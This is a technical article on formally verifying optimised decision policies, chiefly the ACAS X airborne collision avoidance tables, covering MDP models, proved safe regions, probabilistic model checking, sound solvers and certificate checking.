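# Formal verification of machine-optimised decision policies: carrying a safety proof over to the deployed table or code

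## What is a machine-optimised decision policy, and what is deployed?

A machine-optimised decision policy is a rule, calculated by a computer from a model of the task, that gives an action for every state the system can be in. Engineers model how the system and its surroundings behave and assign a penalty to each bad outcome. An optimisation program then finds the action that minimises the penalty in each state. The finished product contains the program's output, which may be a large table of numbers, a neural network or generated code.

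Some of these policies are used in safety-critical systems, for which formal verification aims to give stronger evidence than testing can. That evidence is a mathematical proof, usually one that a computer checks step by step, that a system has a stated property. A proof about a hand-written program can follow the program's logic, but a table with millions of entries has no logic to follow, since any entry can differ arbitrarily from the one beside it. The proof has to be based on a model of the physical situation instead, and someone then has to show that its conclusion holds for the table.

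The best-developed example is ACAS X, a family of airborne collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started as the successor to TCAS, the system on today's airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot an advisory, an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more". The output "clear of conflict" calls for no action. The aircraft carrying the system is the ownship, and the other is the intruder. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

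### Working backwards from the collision

The model behind ACAS X is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, random transitions between states, and costs. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that matters, such as the previous advisory, has to be part of the state.

Dynamic programming finds the best action in such a model by starting at the end. von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt an early version of the ACAS X model from published descriptions and gave the calculation as

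Tₜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + E[ min over a′ of Tₜ₋₁(s′, a′) ]

Here t is the number of seconds until the two aircraft meet horizontally, from 1 to 40. Tₜ(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, c(s, a) is the immediate cost, and E is the average over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. The recursion starts from T₀, which equals the collision cost if the state is an NMAC and zero otherwise. The program computes T₁ from T₀ for every state and action, then T₂ from T₁, and so on, without having to list the possible futures one by one.

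The following example uses invented numbers and is small enough to work through by hand. The only state variable is the height of the ownship above the intruder, from −200 to 200 ft in steps of 100 ft. With no advisory, this height difference stays the same with probability 1/2 and moves up or down one step with probability 1/4 each. After a "climb" advisory, it rises one step with probability 3/4 and stays the same with probability 1/4, because the pilot may not react. "Descend" is the mirror image. A move past the edge of the grid leaves the height difference at the edge. Ending at height difference 0 carries a penalty of 100, and each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 10.

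With one step left and both aircraft at the same height, no advisory costs 1/2 × 100 = 50, and climbing costs 10 + 1/4 × 100 = 35. With two steps left, no advisory costs 1/2 × 35 + 1/2 × 10 = 22.5, and climbing costs 10 + 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 35 = 26.25. The full result, with negative heights left out because they mirror the positive ones, is:

| Height difference | No advisory, 1 step left | Climb, 1 step left | Descend, 1 step left | No advisory, 2 steps left | Climb, 2 steps left | Descend, 2 steps left |
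|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ft | 50 | 35 | 35 | 22.5 | 26.25 | 26.25 |
| 100 ft | 25 | 10 | 85 | 13.75 | 12.5 | 38.75 |
| 200 ft | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 17.5 |

This score table stores the expected cost of each action at each grid state. In its top row, with two steps to go and the aircraft at exactly the same height, the optimal action is to do nothing. Waiting and then acting leads to a collision with probability 1/8, while climbing at once and then acting optimally leads to one with probability 1/16. The optimal policy accepts twice the collision risk because it saves one advisory. If the cost assigned to an advisory were below 6.25 instead of 10, climbing at once would be optimal.

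### From a grid to a decision in flight

Real heights and speeds vary continuously, so the optimiser needs a grid. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou let the height difference run from −1,000 to 1,000 ft and each aircraft's vertical speed from −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min. At the basic resolution, each of these three variables takes 21 values, which makes 9,261 combinations before counting the previous advisory, the pilot's response and the seconds remaining. Five sample values replace the continuous bell curve for the model's random accelerations. If a transition lands between grid states, the program spreads its probability over the surrounding states, giving more weight to nearer ones.

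The same weights return in flight. A grid state at which the table is defined is a cutpoint, and the box of states between neighbouring cutpoints is a cell. For a state s inside a cell, the weight of a corner s′ is a product with one factor for each continuous variable:

weight(s, s′) = (1 − |h − h′|/Δh) × (1 − |v − v′|/Δv) × (1 − |u − u′|/Δu)

where h is the height difference, v and u are the vertical speeds of ownship and intruder, and each Δ is the grid spacing. All other cutpoints have weight zero. This is multilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the values at the corners of the cell. The deployed rule computes that average for each available advisory and picks the advisory with the lowest result:

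chosen advisory = the a that minimises Σ over s′ of weight(s, s′) × Tₜ(s′, a)

In the hand-worked example, an ownship 50 ft above the intruder with two steps left is halfway between the first two rows. The interpolated cost is (22.5 + 13.75)/2 = 18.125 for no advisory and (26.25 + 12.5)/2 = 19.375 for climbing, so the rule gives no advisory. The decision changes at 75 ft, where the table has no entry. The aircraft therefore carries the table together with the interpolation, and the numbers at the cutpoints do not directly show where the advisory changes.

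### ACAS X as built

ACAS X repeats this lookup once a second. Sensors and radio messages from other aircraft give an estimate of the current state, the software queries the table, and the pilot receives any advisory through a display and a voice message. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) lists 16 vertical advisories besides "clear of conflict", and one more for encounters with several intruders. The ACAS X documents use scores, which are costs with the sign reversed, so the action with the highest score is the one with the lowest cost.

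The costs balance preventing NMACs against avoiding unnecessary alerts. An NMAC carries a very large cost. In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's version, smaller costs attach to starting an alert, reversing between climb and descend, and strengthening an advisory already given, while returning to "clear of conflict" earns a small reward. Without the smaller costs, the system would alert at the slightest risk, and pilots would stop trusting it. Jeannin and colleagues point out that the two aims conflict, and that no table can meet both perfectly while the pilot's behaviour is uncertain.

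*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by largely the same team, describes the table of "run 13", a development version for crewed aircraft. The software interpolates two sub-tables in succession, the first with 698,819 points and the second with 38,053,125. The first size is 187 × 37 × 101, the grid values for the angle and magnitude of the relative horizontal motion and for the horizontal distance. The second is 25 × 25 × 45 × 33 × 41. Its first four factors match the grid for the two vertical speeds, the vertical separation, and the current advisory with the pilot's compliance. The remaining 41 would fit one layer for each second from 0 to 40. If so, the first lookup turns the horizontal geometry into time remaining, and the second puts a cost on each advisory given that time. Together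 the grids define about 649 billion distinct cutpoints. Their spacing is uneven. For vertical separation, it is 50 ft when the aircraft are within 400 ft of each other and up to 4,000 ft at the far end.

The software's choice of action depends on both the table and online scores, which are corrections it adds to the table's values in flight. These scores account for factors that the MDP leaves out, such as the ground below or the need to agree with another equipped aircraft on which one climbs and which descends.

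TCAS instead chooses its advisories using rules its designers wrote, based on the geometry of flight paths and the time left until closest approach. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, gives an example of how such rules are revised. TCAS II version 7.0 could fail to reverse an advisory when two aircraft chased each other vertically while staying within 100 ft. This happened in the Yaizu accident in Japan in 2001 and in the collision over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, and version 7.1 added logic to detect it. An engineer can identify the rule that was missing and the one that was added, whereas revising ACAS X means changing the model or the costs and computing a new table, in which any number of entries may change. Testing each path through a program, a standard technique for hand-written code, is also much less effective for ACAS X because, as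 Jeannin and colleagues observe, most of the crucial decisions come from interpolating data.

### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

The variant for airliners, ACAS Xa, has standards and approvals but is not yet in use in the fleet. Its current industry standard, DO-385A, dates from June 2023 and also covers Xo, an extension for special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, applicable since 3 November 2022, recognises both. A European Union (2025) regulation, which entered into force on 10 March 2025 according to FlightGlobal, lets large turbine aeroplanes carry either version 7.1 of the existing logic or ACAS Xa. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, then added a matching equipment standard, ETSO-C219a, in *ED Decision 2025/017/R* (2025).

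Low demand has held back deployment of ACAS Xa. The FAA's equipment standard for Xa took effect in February 2020, but by September 2023 nobody had applied for certification under it, according to the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023). In June 2026, AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported that Xa systems were still not deployed. The manufacturer ACSS told the magazine that US rules would require Xa only on new aircraft types, which puts its arrival between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress intervenes. Two bills prompted by the January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan airport were then before a House and Senate conference. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, has recommended ACAS X for new aircraft and as a retrofit for aircraft that must now carry TCAS.

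For uncrewed aircraft, the standard for ACAS Xu dates from December 2020 and the one for sXu, the version for small drones, from December 2022. Xu can also order turns. In April 2025 EUROCONTROL noted that neither was approved for use in European airspace. ACSS plans to certify Xu equipment in 2027. A helicopter version, Xr, still lacked a finished standard in early 2026. Meanwhile, at least 25,000 aircraft fly with TCAS II. The safety case for ACAS X rests on simulation, flight trials and analysis because it has not yet been tested in airline service.

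### The chain from the world to the cockpit

Between the sky and the advisory stand several artefacts, and a safety argument has to cross from each to the next.

| Link | Claim that the link needs |
|---|---|
| Physical world to model | Real aircraft, pilots and sensors behave enough like the modelled ones for conclusions to transfer |
| Model to solver | The solver finds the lowest expected cost in the model, and the grid does not distort the answer too far |
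| Solver to table | The stored numbers match what the solver computed, after any rounding or compression |
| Table to lookup code | The code interpolates correctly and returns the advisory with the lowest cost |
| Lookup code to whole system | State estimates, online scores and surrounding rules do not turn a safe choice into an unsafe one |

The first link is the hardest to prove because one end of it is not a mathematical object. For example, in von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model, a pilot who has not yet reacted to an initial advisory starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second, so about 77% of pilots would be complying after 8 seconds and about 89% after 12. Using radar data on TCAS II in European airspace, EUROCONTROL found that pilots correctly followed 55% of initial advisories at 8 seconds and 54% at 12. The comparison is rough, since the radar study counts an excessive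 response as incorrect and concerns a different system. But the observed figure does not rise between 8 and 12 seconds, which suggests that much non-compliance has a cause other than delay. A model that includes only slow responses would leave this out.

The last link can fail even if the table is perfect. Both TCAS II and ACAS Xa suppress their avoidance advisories close to the ground, below 900 ft for a descending aircraft and 1,100 ft for a climbing one, to limit nuisance alerts. The airliner in the Washington collision was below that limit, so its TCAS gave a traffic warning but no instruction to climb or descend. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) reported to the NTSB's board that, in simulation, lowering one hand-set threshold, the ACAS Xa altitude limit, to 300 ft cut the risk of an NMAC by more than 90%.

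Even if every link held, the table would be optimal only for the model, which is a weaker property than safety. The optimiser minimises an average over possible futures, so the optimal policy can allow a rare collision if preventing it would require many extra alerts elsewhere. The effect in the two-step example also appears in the much larger model. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found that when the aircraft start at the same height, their computed policy waits a long time before alerting. It waits because the model's random motion will probably separate the aircraft, and the better manoeuvre is then to go the opposite way from the intruder.

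They found a more troubling region just before the aircraft meet, at nearly equal heights, where the policy gives no advisory although a collision is imminent. They call this an artefact of the costs. It probably happens because, once no manoeuvre can do much to change the outcome, an alert only adds its own cost to the total. A pilot who hears no alert might reasonably assume that the aircraft is safe.

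A useful safety claim has to specify the states and the assumptions about both aircraft under which a given advisory prevents a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Safety cannot mean that an NMAC never happens, because no flyable advisory will keep two aircraft apart if they are head-on at the same altitude and too close to manoeuvre.

### Model, prove, compare

Jeannin and colleagues built their verification around claims of that form, in a project that the FAA sponsored as part of ACAS X development. They began with a model of the encounter that is independent of the MDP. The model is a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions (here, the advisories) with continuous motion described by differential equations. They used it to derive a safe region for each advisory, the set of states from which following that advisory never leads to an NMAC in the model. They then proved the regions correct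 with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Finally, they compared the table's advisory at every cutpoint with the advisories that the proof allows. This confirmed large parts of the table but also found billions of points where it conflicted with the proved rule, some of which led to design changes.

Regions are proved safe first, without reference to the table, and the table is then checked against them. According to the 2016 paper, the lookup table has 29,212,664 interpolation regions, and applying hybrid-system methods to it directly is intractable. A safe region is a formula, so checking one cutpoint against it takes simple arithmetic instead of a search through possible flight paths. When the developers issue a new table, the formula and its proof remain valid and only the comparison has to run again.

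Jeannin and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the same three steps, modelling, proving and comparing, could work for other collision avoidance systems and even for other systems designed using optimisation or machine learning. The method does not depend on how the numbers in the table were produced, but it does require a property that can be stated exactly and a physical model simple enough to support a proof. Collision avoidance meets both requirements unusually well, because an NMAC is defined by two distances and most aircraft fly nearly straight over the half minute or so that matters.

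## What can be proved about the optimisation model and its solver?

The safe regions come from a model that is independent of the MDP, but engineers can also prove properties of the MDP itself. They can calculate how often two aircraft collide in the MDP under the computed policy, and they can check that the table contains the values the recursion defines.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. A policy fixes that choice, so each state has a single probability distribution over next states. This gives a Markov chain, a random process with no decisions left in it, called the chain induced by the policy.

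A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes such a chain and calculates the probability of a given event from every state. If the event has a deadline, the calculation is the dynamic programming recursion without the costs and without the minimum:

pₜ(s) = Σ over s′ of P(s, s′) × pₜ₋₁(s′)

Here P(s, s′) is the probability that the chain moves from s to s′, and pₜ(s) is the probability of ending in an NMAC with t steps left. The starting value p₀(s) is 1 if s is an NMAC and 0 otherwise.

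In the small example with five heights, with one step left, the optimal policy climbs if the aircraft are level, so p₁(0) = 1/4, and p₁ is 0 at every other height. With two steps left, the policy gives no advisory if the aircraft are level, so p₂(0) = 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

A model checker can also analyse the MDP without fixing a policy, by taking the minimum or maximum over the actions at each step. In the same example, the collision probability from level flight with two steps left ranges from 1/16 to 11/16, depending on the policy. The maximum comes from a policy that climbs away and then descends back.

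The recursion covers every path through the chain, whereas simulation samples only some. This matters most for events too rare to appear in a sample.

### Three properties of the rebuilt ACAS X

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou did this for their version of the ACAS X model, which has 4,815,720 states at the basic resolution. This is the product of 9,261 combinations of height and speeds, 40 seconds, and a further factor of 13. The 13 is consistent with one state for "clear of conflict" and two for each of six advisories, depending on whether the pilot follows it.

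They first tried existing tools, but these could not express the interpolation. PRISM, a widely used model checker, loaded a simplified model without interpolation, but they stopped the analysis after ten minutes. The values for t seconds depend only on those for t − 1, so their own program keeps one layer in memory instead of forty. It also recalculates transition probabilities instead of storing them.

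The properties are in PCTL, a logic for statements about the probability of sequences of events. In every starting state, the aircraft are 40 seconds from meeting and no advisory is in force.

The first property is the probability of an NMAC, which was at most 6.92 × 10⁻⁴ over all starting states. Most of these NMACs came from pilots who reacted late, so von Essen and Giannakopoulou also calculated the probability given that the pilot always reacts at once. The highest value was then 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower.

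The second figure is a conditional probability in a model where pilots obey a new advisory within a second with probability 1/6, or 1/5 if it is a strengthened one. An encounter that needs a prompt response to one of each therefore gets only 1/30 of the weight it would have if pilots were always prompt. But even 30 times 2.30 × 10⁻⁸ is only about a thousandth of the original figure, so the conclusion that slow pilots account for most of the risk holds.

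The model checker can also output the most likely path to a bad event. In one likely path to a collision when the pilot responds promptly, the ownship starts 1,000 ft below the intruder and climbs at 2,500 ft/min. It would pass well above the intruder, so the system issues no advisory. With 22 seconds left, the intruder also begins to climb, and the height difference levels off. Seven seconds later the system orders a descent, and a second after that a steeper one. At that moment the intruder's climb slows, and the two aircraft pass 100 ft apart, which counts as an NMAC. The intruder has to change its vertical speed twice, at the worst possible times, and von Essen and Giannakopoulou found it encouraging that the most likely failure was so contrived.

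The second property concerns the region described earlier, just before the aircraft meet, where the policy gives no advisory although a collision is close. The formula expresses the probability of reaching a state where the next output is certain to be "clear of conflict" and the chance of an NMAC is above 10%. If both aircraft are in level flight less than 100 ft apart in height, with no advisory in force, this probability is 1 during roughly the last 12 seconds. But from the starting states it is never more than 0.3%, so the flaw is hard to reach, at least with the model's random motion.

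The third property is the split advisory, in which the system gives an alert, withdraws it and then alerts again. Pilots dislike split advisories, but the model's costs do not directly penalise them because the costs apply only to changes from one second to the next. Split advisories again occurred mainly when pilots did not follow the advisory, but they also occurred when pilots responded promptly. In one path, the ownship is descending at 2,500 ft/min towards an intruder that also starts to descend. The system orders a climb for two seconds, withdraws the order when the intruder levels off, and orders a descent one second later.

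Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspect that the costs encourage this. Switching directly from climb to descend incurs the reversal cost, whereas returning to "clear of conflict" for a second in between earns a small reward and then incurs only the lower cost of a new alert. If they are right, the optimiser has found a loophole in the costs, and checking the solver would not reveal it, because the solver correctly optimised the costs it was given.

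### What a finer grid changes

All of these probabilities are exact for the finite model, apart from rounding, but the model only approximates continuous flight. To measure the effect of this approximation, von Essen and Giannakopoulou evaluated the same policy on finer grids and in a simulation without a grid. They averaged the results over sampled encounters in which the aircraft were already on course to meet at nearly the same height. The original policy uses 21 values per variable, while the finer one uses 41, with newly chosen costs.

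| Where the policy is evaluated | NMAC probability, original policy | NMAC probability, finer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with 41 values per variable | 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.19 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Grid with 101 values per speed and 201 for height | 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.31 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Simulation without a grid (95% interval) | 2.48 to 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.06 to 2.16 × 10⁻⁴ |

The coarser grid in the table overstates the original policy's collision probability by a factor of nearly two, probably because the model spreads each outcome over the neighbouring grid states. With a height spacing of 100 ft, for instance, an aircraft that ends up 150 ft away counts as half a collision. The error is on the safe side here, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou warn that this is not guaranteed.

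Recomputing the policy on finer grids with the original costs raised the collision probability and reduced the number of alerts. The new policies did have a lower expected total cost, which is all that the optimiser guarantees. The extra information from the finer grid allowed fewer alerts in exchange for more collisions. The effect of a given set of costs therefore depends on the grid, and an engineer who refines the grid has to choose the costs again.

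Von Essen and Giannakopoulou built a search for costs that meet an engineer's targets. The engineer sets a target for each measure, such as the collision probability and the expected number of alerts. Each choice of costs gives an optimal policy and a proof that no policy does better on the sum of the measures weighted by those costs. By combining these results, the search either finds costs that meet the targets or proves that no policy in the model can meet them. In their tests, it needed little more than 100 policies. With the costs chosen this way, a finer grid for height alone cut the collision probability to about 85% of the original policy's. Refining only the vertical speeds left it at about 99.5%.

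Even then, comparisons between policies did not always carry over from one grid to another. On a grid with 41 values per variable, the finer policy in the table was at least as good as the original on every measure. On the finest grid, it was still better on collisions but gave slightly more alerts. The paper recommends comparing policies in simulation before making a final choice.

### When a solver stops too early

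The ACAS X recursion ends after 40 steps, so its solver needs no test for when the answer is good enough. Many other MDPs have no step limit, for example when the question is whether a robot ever collides. The standard method for these, value iteration, repeats the recursion, usually until no value has changed by more than a small amount ε since the last round.

This test can accept a wrong answer. For example, each step from a certain state might lead to a collision with probability 0.0000005, to permanent safety with the same probability, and otherwise back to the same state. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the probability of an eventual collision is 1/2. Value iteration starts from 0, and after one round the value is 0.0000005. This change is below the threshold ε = 10⁻⁶, so the program stops and reports a collision risk of one in two million.

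The problem also affected established tools. Quatmann and Katoen ran PRISM and another model checker, Storm, on a small MDP whose correct answer is 0.75, and with ε = 10⁻⁶ both returned 0.7248 (*Sound Value Iteration*, 2018). According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), every model checker had relied on such best-effort tests until researchers found a sound one a few years earlier. The flaw could go unnoticed for so long because the values in most case studies converge fast enough to keep the reported answer within the intended error (*Optimistic Value Iteration*, 2019).

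Interval iteration fixes the test by running the recursion twice, once starting from 0 and once from 1. The true probability always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when they are less than 2ε apart and return the midpoint. In the example above, the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.999999 per round, so the program needs about 13 million rounds. PRISM and Storm needed roughly 300,000 rounds on Quatmann and Katoen's MDP, and both gave a correct answer.

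The upper sequence can get stuck if a policy can circle among some states for ever. For example, a state with a "wait" action that leads back to itself can keep the value 1 indefinitely, because waiting always returns the state's current value. The program therefore has to find such loops first and merge each one into a single state. Expected costs are also difficult because they have no natural upper limit to start from. Quatmann and Katoen do not need a starting bound, because they track the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps and derive both bounds from that. Their method was about 20% faster on average on their benchmarks.

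### Proving the solver, or checking its answer

A sound algorithm can still have errors in its published description or its implementation. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a subtle omission that affects one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. In the model checker mcsta, the code for interval iteration on expected rewards failed to converge on some inputs.

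One response is to prove the solver itself correct. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2023) does this in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every logical step. It covers backward induction for problems with a fixed number of steps, the kind of calculation that produces the ACAS X table. It also covers value iteration and related methods for problems with no final step, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. This discounting makes the error shrink by a known factor each round, so the size of the last change does limit the remaining error. The work also corrected a mistake in a textbook proof.

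Their programs use exact arithmetic, which is slow. They found that an unverified program could do every round but the last in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, leaving only the last to the verified program. Kohlen and colleagues verified a version of interval iteration that itself runs in floating point. The program rounds the lower sequence down and the upper one up, so rounding errors can widen the interval but never exclude the true value. The proof extends from the mathematical definition of an MDP to low-level code for the LLVM compiler system, and the verified code is about as fast as leading unverified tools.

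The other response is to leave the solver unverified and check its answer. A certificate is extra output that makes such a check easy. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, by Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), gives one for each kind of bound. To certify that the probability of reaching a bad state is at most x(s) from every state s, it is enough that x(s) is 1 at the bad states and that every other state satisfies

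Σ over s′ of P(s, s′) × x(s′) ≤ x(s)

For an MDP, the left-hand side takes the maximum over the actions to bound the worst policy, or the minimum to bound the best. The proof uses value iteration from 0, which starts below x. If the values are below x in one round, the inequality keeps them below x in the next. The true probabilities are the limit of these values, so they cannot exceed x.

In the example with the slow collision, the correct value 1/2 passes the check, because 0.0000005 × 1 + 0.0000005 × 0 + 0.999999 × 1/2 = 1/2. The wrong value, 0.0000005, fails as an upper bound, because putting it in place of 1/2 on the left-hand side gives nearly 0.000001, which is larger. The check takes one line of arithmetic, although a sound solver needs millions of rounds to find the right answer.

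A certificate for lower bounds needs a ranking function as well as the reversed inequality, because a non-target state that only leads back to itself satisfies that inequality with x(s) = 1, although its probability of reaching the target is 0. The ranking function gives each state a number of steps within which it can reach the target. Any state outside the target with a positive lower bound must have a finite rank, and the checker can also confirm the ranks locally.

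Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that valid certificates imply correct bounds, and they generated a checker from the proof. Producing certificates was harder than checking them, because ordinary rounding often breaks inequalities that hold with almost no slack. To prevent this, they controlled the direction of rounding and averaged each new value with the old one. With these measures or with an exact solver, Storm produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems. The checks also exposed bugs in their additions to Storm. The verified checker usually took no more than 30 seconds for MDPs with up to about a million states, but generating certificates usually ran out of time above ten million states.

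With a certificate, engineers can use any solver, including a commercial one whose code they cannot see, and change solvers without a new proof. A verified solver removes the need to produce, store and read back certificates, but each new algorithm needs its own proof. The two approaches also combine well. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) verifies the main algorithm of a method for very large MDPs with a compact description, and uses a verified checker to confirm the answers of an outside linear optimisation solver. Neither approach covers the whole chain from model to result. Chatterjee and colleagues, for example, did not verify the steps that read the files and build the MDP from its description.

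The original ACAS X table would be at the upper end of what such general tools can handle, but its fixed 40 steps make the check simpler. A checker can recompute the right-hand side of the recursion for each entry from the entries one second later in the encounter. If every entry is within η of the recomputed value, errors can add up to at most tη after t steps, or 40η over the whole table. An action whose entry is lower than every other action's by more than 80η is then certainly optimal at that grid state. The check takes about as much computation as producing the table, but a short, separately verified program can do it.

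Checking a property in every state of a finite MDP proves that it holds for the MDP. The property may still fail in continuous flight, however fine the grid, because the advisory can change between cutpoints.

### Learned policies and unknown policies

The same methods apply to neural-network policies learned by trial and error, if there is a model to check them against. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a tool that starts from the initial state, computes the policy's action, adds the possible next states and repeats the process from each of them. The tool builds only the part of the MDP that the policy can reach, which may be small enough to check even if the whole MDP is not.

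Gross tested it on a benchmark for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The MDP has 717 states and 25 combinations of drug doses, with probabilities estimated from about 17,000 patient records. It is small enough to check in full, and the survival probability ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751 across all possible policies. The trained policy reached that maximum, which is less impressive than it sounds because Gross first trained the network to copy an optimal policy computed by the model checker, then replaced every suboptimal action during further training.

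Removing the network's inputs one at a time and checking the policy again showed that it relied mostly on the dose of fluids given in the previous four hours, and much less on the patient's changing condition. Gross suspects that the policy learned to continue or adjust the last dose, which might fail on patients unlike those in the records. A policy can thus be provably optimal in the model and still choose doses for reasons that a doctor would not accept.

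Sometimes a property has to hold whatever the policy does, for example because another company supplies the component that makes the choices. In *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026) study this problem for several kinds of failure, whose probabilities must together stay in a given safe set under every policy. In their example, one action leads to two kinds of failure with probability 0.005 each, and another leads to them with probabilities 0.009 and 0.001. The requirement limits the sum of the squares of these probabilities, which is the probability that two independent runs end in the same kind of failure. The sum is 0.00005 for the first action and 0.000082 for the second, and no random mixture of the two gives a larger sum than the second, so every policy meets a limit of 0.0001.

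Listing all policies is impossible in larger models, so the method starts with a set that contains every achievable combination of failure probabilities. It repeatedly uses a model checker to find the highest weighted sum of these probabilities that any policy can produce, and removes all combinations with a higher sum. The proof is complete once the remaining set fits inside the set of safe combinations. Bao and colleagues took this loop from earlier work and improved the choice of weights. For collision avoidance, a requirement on all policies would be too strong, since some policy can always steer into the intruder. The requirement becomes useful once a rule has removed the dangerous actions.

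If there is a simulator but no MDP small enough to check, statistics can provide a weaker guarantee. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, train a neural network on a set of simulated scenarios and then test it on random new ones. They add any failures to the training set and repeat the process until a test finds none. Then, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of a scenario that violates the requirement is at most ε. They set both δ and ε to 1%.

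Such a test works because a policy that fails in more than 1% of scenarios has a chance below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%, of succeeding in 459 random ones in a row. Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000 successes in a row. They also applied the safety part of the test to 25 published policies for four simulated walking robots, and 19 failed.

A failure rate of up to 1% would be useless for collision avoidance, and the number of simulations needed to establish a lower rate grows quickly. By the same reasoning, showing with 99% confidence that a probability is at most 2.30 × 10⁻⁸ would take about 200 million simulated encounters without a single failure. The model checker calculated a figure that small directly, but it needed a complete model.

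### Inherited assumptions and new versions

The main objection is that the check shares the optimiser's assumptions. If the model is wrong about how pilots behave, the policy is optimised for the wrong behaviour and the model checker evaluates it under the same error. This is a serious concern for von Essen and Giannakopoulou's results, because the collision probability depends heavily on how fast pilots react, and the European radar data suggest that some never do. The figure of 6.92 × 10⁻⁴ may therefore be too low for real encounters, even though it is calculated exactly.

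The objection is weaker if the checker uses a different model from the one the optimiser used. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou note that their tool allows this. They changed only the grid, but planned to add an intruder with an adversarial pilot. In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) calculated the probabilities of collisions and of undesirable advisory sequences for every state of a Markov chain, along with the most likely paths to them. They then confirmed many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system. Simulation can therefore be used to check whether problems found by the model checker also occur in the full system.

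A second objection is that the work has to start again with every new version, because a new table induces a new chain and all the probabilities change. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's numbers, for example, do not describe the system that the FAA later approved. But the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues can be reused, even if the pilot's assumed delay or acceleration changes, because these are symbols in the formulas. Some results about the MDP can be reused too. A bound over all policies still holds after any change to the costs, as long as the available actions and the transition probabilities stay the same. A proof about a solver or a certificate checker holds for every MDP of the kind it covers.

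The probabilities also show what safe regions cannot, such as how likely a dangerous state is, or how often pilots will receive an alert that the system then withdraws. A checked table also helps engineers find the cause of a bad advisory. If the table's numbers are known to be optimal for the model, a programming error in the solver cannot explain the lack of an advisory just before a collision, so the engineers have to change the costs or the model.

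## How can safe actions be proved without looking at the table?

Jeannin and colleagues derived their safe regions from a model that contains every path a pilot complying with an advisory could fly. The model has no grid, probabilities or costs, and a proof that a region is safe has to cover all of these paths, however unlikely.

### The encounter

The simplest version of the model, in the 2016 paper by Jeannin and colleagues, makes five assumptions:

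- Seen from above, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed.
- The intruder's vertical speed is also constant.
- The system knows all positions and speeds exactly.
- The pilot reacts at once, accelerates vertically at g/4 or more until the vertical speed meets the advisory, and then keeps complying.
- An advisory is always in force, so "clear of conflict" never occurs.

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, so g/4 is about 8.04 ft/s². The figure comes from the ACAS X design work, which uses g/3 when an advisory strengthens an earlier one. The model sets no upper limit on acceleration or vertical speed, because an advisory such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" sets none. Later versions of the model drop the last two assumptions and allow for pilots who are slow to respond and periods without an advisory.

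Two numbers describe an advisory, the target vertical speed vₜ and the sign w. The sign is +1 if the pilot has to stay above vₜ and −1 if the pilot has to stay below it. "Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" becomes w = +1 and vₜ = 25 ft/s, and "do not climb" becomes w = −1 and vₜ = 0. One theorem therefore covers all 16 ordinary advisories and would cover new ones of the same form. Only the advisory for several intruders does not fit.

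### From three dimensions to two

The two distances that define an NMAC mark out a flat cylinder around the ownship, which Jeannin and colleagues call a puck. The straight-line assumption lets them treat every encounter as head-on, though few real ones are.

Relative to the ownship, the intruder moves along a straight horizontal line. Let n be the distance at which this line passes the ownship, and s the distance that the intruder still has to cover to reach the nearest point on it. By Pythagoras, the horizontal distance r satisfies r² = s² + n². Since n never changes, the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other exactly when

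s² ≤ 500² − n²

If n is more than 500 ft, an NMAC is impossible and any advisory is safe. Otherwise the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one at distance s, with a narrower puck of radius √(500² − n²). For example, if the intruder's line passes 300 ft to one side, the puck's radius is 400 ft.

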